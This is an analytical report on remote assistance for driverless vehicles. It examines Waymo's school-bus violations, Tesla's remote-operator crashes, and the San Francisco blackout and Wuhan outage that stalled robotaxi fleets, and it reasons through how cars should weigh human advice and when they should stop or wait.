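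The school district in Austin, Texas, was not satisfied and told NHTSA of 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that would not explain an incident on December 1, when the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

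Koopman notes that Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or routed them away from buses. Managers had the most time to intervene, as in Tempe.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On January 12, 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo car in Austin did stop for a school bus and request help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

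1. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
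5. An agent in Novi answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the car was behind the bus, but according to the NTSB, it approached from the front.

The car had already stopped and could have waited until the bus left, so lack of time was not the problem. The NTSB has not said how long the agent took to answer or why the answer was wrong. The picture may have been unclear, or the cars driving past may have led the agent to think that the bus was not loading. The question was also poorly designed because it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car's system could not distinguish between the two.

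The agent's location also matters for the dispute about foreign staff. This agent worked in Michigan, so requiring agents to work in the United States would not have prevented the error.

### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

A simple calculation shows why rejecting a wrong answer is difficult. Suppose that the software combines its own estimate with the agent's answer using Bayes' rule:

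odds of active signals after "No" = odds before × P("No" if active) / P("No" if inactive)

If the software is 80% sure that the signals are active, the odds before the agent answers are 4 to 1. If agents answer correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are active, a "No" multiplies these odds by 0.01/0.99 and lowers the estimated chance that the signals are active to about 4%. If agents are right only 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 31%, and a cautious car should keep waiting.

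Waymo has not published such figures or said that its software works this way. But any system that consults people because they are usually right will tend to accept their occasional mistakes. If the software had put the probability that the signals were active at 99.9%, the same "No" from a 99% reliable agent would have lowered it only to 91%, and the software could have rejected the answer, but there would have been little reason to ask the agent in the first place.

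The companies' claim is more convincing for collisions. In its recall report, Waymo stressed that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the Santa Monica crash shows that a child can step out from behind a large vehicle too late for the car to stop, which is why the law requires drivers to wait for school buses.

Waymo could make such errors less likely without better agents. Waiting for a bus usually takes a minute or so, while passing one wrongly could kill a child, so Waymo could require much stronger evidence before the car moves, such as answers from two agents. In the example with 99% reliable agents, two "No" answers would reduce the chance of active signals to about 0.04% if the agents' errors were independent, which they would not be if both agents were looking at the same blurred picture. A stricter rule would be that whenever the software detects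 a stop arm, the car waits until the arm retracts or the bus drives away, whatever the agent says.

### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved their school bus safety violations. NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

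The incidents after the fix could have several causes. The original fault may have persisted in some situations, or the software may have had a different fault. In other incidents, an agent may have given a wrong answer, as on January 12, and changing how the software treats priority vehicles would not prevent agents' errors. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes. A count of the cars that had requested help from an agent would be especially useful.

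The public can't yet judge the scale of Waymo's school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential and lists only eight citations from the Austin district. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behavior and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

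### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly, and their mistakes are easier to identify. By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes with a remote operator driving, according to a count in Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). Three have been described in some detail.

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and failed to move forward, so the safety monitor on board requested support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported a minor injury, presumably to the monitor, since there were no passengers.

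In January 2026, also in Austin, the safety monitor in a Tesla Robotaxi asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes Tesla's reports on both crashes.

In May 2026, a Tesla Robotaxi in Houston needed help leaving a dead-end street. Under remote control, it went onto a grassy slope, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the operator was trying to recover it. No one was injured, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

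In each case the car was stuck and there was no emergency, so the operator could have taken more time. All three speeds were below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey. The limit probably kept the damage small, since a car at 9 mph has 9% of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. But low speed did not prevent the mistakes, as was also true of Vay's trainees.

Tesla did not state in its reports whether poor video, delay or a simple steering error caused the crashes, or whether the safety monitor in the first two tried to stop the car. Shared control might have prevented those two crashes, because a fence and a barricade are large enough to detect, but a hidden stump is harder to detect.

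The reports also do not make clear who was driving. Tesla wrote that the Houston car's ADS "was being supported remotely", and it recorded its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. In two of the five, it did not mark a remote operator in the form's driver-type field, so a search of that field alone would have missed them. The fence and barricade cases became public only in May 2026 because Tesla withheld its written accounts for almost a year.

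In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This is expected, since the companies' staff do not drive remotely. It does not show that their agents make fewer mistakes, because the reporting form has no separate field for a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Sorting the failures

These cases are often grouped together as failures of automation or of human backup, but they call for different remedies.

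| What went wrong | Cases | Did the vehicle or its monitor request help? | Did a person have time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system did not deal with the hazard and the supervisor was not watching | Tempe; San Antonio; Philadelphia | Too late to be useful, or not at all | Probably, if watching the road |
| The fallback maneuver caused further harm | Cruise, San Francisco | The car contacted the center but did not wait | A few seconds at most |
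| A child appeared too late for remote help | Santa Monica | Not before the collision | No |
| The software misapplied a traffic rule | School buses in fall 2025 | None mentioned in the recall report | Yes, if the car had waited and asked |
| An assistant gave a wrong answer and the software accepted it | Austin, January 12, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| A remote driver hit an object | Tesla's fence, barricade and stump crashes | Yes, in the first two; the third car needed help to leave a street | Yes |

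Better driver monitoring could help in the first group but not in the others. Faster connections would have made little difference in most of them. More remote staff would not have corrected the "No" in Austin unless the company had them check one another's answers.

Investigators start with crashes and violations, so the table can't show how often people fail when a vehicle needs them. An agent who correctly tells a car to wait for a school bus doesn't prompt an investigation. Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in a single quarter, and the cases above include one wrong answer, from another state. That case shows that the software doesn't always catch bad advice, but it can't show how often agents are wrong.

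Crash reports leave out remote interventions that end safely, so Electrek's statement that every intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision does not show how often interventions lead to crashes. Five crashes would be one in every 100 attempts if Tesla's operators had driven stuck cars 500 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of attempts.

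Koopman suggests from a rough calculation that Waymo's record of passing school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. That could be right, but a reliable comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Human drivers also break this law, and were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

Where investigators look also depends on who records violations. Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph passing cars, and Koopman says this is the main reason most of the reports come from Austin. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations by automated vehicles around its buses. Waymo's cars may commit fewer violations in Los Angeles, or fewer of the district's buses may have cameras to record them.

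## When a whole fleet needs help at once

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal. By early evening, though, so many of them were asking for a person's confirmation before crossing that some sat blocking the streets while they waited. Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission this timeline in January 2026:

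| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | Cars began to detect dark signals but had no notable trouble crossing |
| About 3 PM | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended rides and sped up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

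Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, some of which had parked out of the way.

The count of stops overstates the trouble at dark signals because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. But it leaves out how long each stop lasted. Each lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours. If they averaged ten minutes, the total would be 266 hours.

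### Why the cars asked

A signal can look dark because it has no power or because glare hides a working light. A car that mistakes a working red light for a dark one may drive into cross traffic that has a green light. An example with invented numbers shows why asking a person made sense on a normal day. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the software reports darkness at 98% of dark signals and at 0.1% of working ones. The chance that a signal reported as dark really is dark is then

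(0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 50%

A second opinion is well worth getting at those odds. But in a blackout area where 90% of signals are dark, the same report is right 99.99% of the time, so asking for one is almost pointless.

Waymo's cars waited for an answer when they asked the remote center about a dark traffic signal, which they don't do for most requests, so any delay at the center held up the cars. Waymo says that requiring this confirmation had worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting the rule to the size of its fleet.

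A shortage of agents may not fully explain the backlog. Waymo later said it had 70 agents for its whole fleet. At 30 seconds per request, that many agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, and the cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals in the entire day. The requests may have come in bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds or needed agents with a particular certification.

Poor sorting of requests is another possibility. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxi companies manage their queues badly enough to create longer delays than a lack of staff would. Smith also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars wait in one lane and a single agent answers them in random order, taking 30 seconds each, the front car gets its answer after 90 seconds on average, instead of the 30 it would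 take if it were answered first. None of the cars can move until then, and the answers already given to those behind it may be out of date. Waymo has since told the city that it is setting up a form of triage, which is consistent with Smith's guess but does not confirm it.

### The city's account

San Francisco officials described the consequences at a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

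Waymo had written in January that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, and that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand. Both accounts can be true, because a car can delay an ambulance without anyone having to move it. SFCTA said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably misread Waymo's count, which was of over 1,500 stops by at most 829 cars. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

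Waymo apologized at the hearing and said that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders, which a fire crew would call to get a car out of its way. Company representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars each remote operator served or when the company would have more capacity. In its January filing, Waymo had argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address, a claim that is hard to reconcile with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

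Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The timeline largely supports him. Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the cars' requests for help surged, and it had known about the outage for much longer. In Waymo's defense, its cars had coped for five hours, and people still needed rides when some train stations had closed.

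The failure was also partly one of design, because engineers had programmed the cars to wait for an answer. That rule made it harder to withdraw the fleet. If 400 cars each cross five dark signals on the way out and request confirmation at half of them, they generate 1,000 more requests. A company that recalls its cars only after a backlog has formed will therefore add to it.

### Two fixes and a partial test

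Waymo reported two changes by the end of January. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, marking the region is like raising the software's estimate of how many nearby signals are dark from one in 1,000 to 90%.

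The marking system is more valuable than an alert because it removes work, while an alert helps only if a manager acts on it. But the marking has to be accurate. If it stays in place after power returns, a car may too readily classify a signal hidden by glare as dark.

Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers again on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but nobody was hurt. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie to the state's transportation secretary, in which he wrote that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and eventually brought traffic to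 a standstill.

It is unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, but Uber is a competitor. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points to the large number of private cars as another cause. Waymo replied to the criticism by listing big events it had served successfully, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

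On July 4, Waymo did poorly at keeping its cars out of a traffic jam that it had months to prepare for. The reported problem was crowds and traffic rather than dark signals, so the evening did not test the blackout marking, and an alert tied to requests about dark signals would probably not have gone off. California's two-minute limit for redirecting a fleet would not free a car that is already boxed in, and a remote agent cannot recharge it.

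Lurie also wrote that the manual overrides that police and firefighters use to move the cars reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If so, that is more worrying than the stalls, because emergency crews need an override most when remote help is slow. Lurie wants companies to prove their cars can handle large incidents before deploying them. Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work for a while, but not once people depend on them to commute.

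### The Wuhan outage

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, central China, stopped almost simultaneously on March 31, 2026. Police said the cars began stopping on major roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 PM, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters reported that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police said nobody was injured and passengers could get out safely, though videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

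The only official explanation is a preliminary one, "system failure". City transport officials promised in April to publish their findings, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The most common unofficial explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered this more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot.

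If the connection did fail, remote staff could do very little. They could not have seen through the cars' cameras, approved a maneuver or used Baidu's remote driving service, all of which need the same kind of link. They could still talk to passengers, arrange refunds and send people to the scene, but even that went unevenly:

- One passenger pressed the SOS button after ten minutes and reached an agent within seconds, who blamed a network fault and told him he could get out.
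- Another found that the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).
- A third, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past.

Lu said his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. This suggests that at least one car could still move out of the way, either because its connection had returned or because its own software could manage the maneuver. If the software could manage it, the car should have moved over when it first lost contact.

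### China's pause on permits

China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles in April, according to anonymous sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their programs. The pause kept companies from adding cars, starting pilot projects or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*.

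The pause has since ended gradually. The review finished in late June, and some cities were issuing permits again by late July (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). Each city still had to make its own safety assessment, and an early permit for the developer Momenta in Shenzhen covered only tests (Tessier, *Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026). By October, the carmaker Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). Momenta received test plates in Changsha on December 4 (钛媒体, *Momenta获长沙自动驾驶道路测试资质*). Baidu's service in Wuhan returned in August, at first only in outlying districts.

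Cities have therefore resumed approvals even though the public still doesn't know what went wrong in Wuhan. Regulators may know more, but outsiders cannot judge whether other companies' fleets have the same weakness.

A new Chinese national standard may address this problem. A near-final draft from June required an automated driving system (ADS) to control the vehicle reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The government announced the standard in August, and it takes effect in July 2027, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Baidu's engineers presumably considered stopping reasonable, so the standard's effect will depend largely on how inspectors interpret that word.

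### When a stopped car is the hazard

Stopping is the usual fallback because a stationary car cannot drive into anyone. Tandon and colleagues object that this assumes everyone else can adapt to the stationary car. Their examples include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the road. In Austin, cars that pulled over as a precaution in severe weather partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

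These cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. Nobody counts the stops that prevented a collision, so the cases can show that stopping sometimes does harm but not that cars stop too often.

Whether a car should wait depends on how long the wait will be. Waiting is worthwhile only while

r × t < p × h

where t is the waiting time, r is the harm done by each minute of blocking the road, p is the chance that driving on would be a mistake, and h is the harm such a mistake would do. Suppose that crossing against a working signal is as bad as blocking a lane for 2,000 minutes. In the earlier example, an apparently dark signal on a normal day has a 50% chance of being a working one, so the car should wait for as long as an answer could plausibly take. In the blackout, p is only about 0.011%, and waiting stops being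 worthwhile after about 14 seconds. A confirmation rule that was sensible when outages were small and answers came promptly can therefore do harm in a large blackout without any change to the software.

On a fast road, r is much higher. A driver at 80 km/h (50 mph) who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 meters to stop. If a truck ahead hides a stationary robotaxi and swerves away when the driver is 40 meters from it, the driver will hit the robotaxi at about 73 km/h unless there is room to steer around it. All three people killed in the Ford crashes of 2024 were in stopped cars. Nobody was injured in Wuhan, but that was partly luck.

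Smith thinks the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. The Wuhan cars fit that description well. San Francisco is a less clear case, because a human driver also stops at a dark signal, though not for several minutes. A stricter definition would not clear stalled cars from the road, but it could prevent a company from getting a driverless permit for a system that needs someone to move it out of a traffic lane.

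Tandon and colleagues would rather make cars better at following directions from people at the scene. This could have helped in the blackout, when police were directing traffic at some intersections, because a car that follows an officer's signals needs to ask a remote agent less often. One system they cite recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. Smoke, darkness and bystanders waving their arms would make the task harder.

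### Too many requests or no connection

The two outages looked alike from the street but need different remedies.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The remote center could not answer requests fast enough | Probably the link between the cars and Baidu's central system |
| How it developed | Over several hours | Almost at once |
| What the cars could still do | Drive, and cross many dark signals | Apparently very little until help came |
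| What remote staff could do | Answer requests, but late | Talk to passengers and send crews |
| Would more remote staff have helped? | Yes, if the company had also sorted requests well | Only with phone calls |
| Most useful remedy | Fewer requests and an earlier withdrawal | Software on board that can leave the traffic lane without a connection |

Waymo's blackout marking reduces requests by sending shared information to many cars, but it also makes those cars more dependent on a central system, and a wrong message could mislead all of them at once. Backup mobile networks would help if one network failed, but they would not help a remote center that already had too many requests.

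An earthquake could cause both problems at once by cutting power to traffic signals and damaging the mobile network. Koopman raised the possibility of thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads after an earthquake, and Smith asked what would have happened in San Francisco if wireless communication had failed too. Waymo could not have told its cars about the blackout, and a car programmed to wait for confirmation would have received none. Such a car would need a time limit, after which it would treat the signal as a four-way stop and look for somewhere to park.

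Companies could test whether their cars can do this before a disaster happens. They could cut the connection to a few cars with safety drivers on board, on different kinds of road, and record where each one stops.
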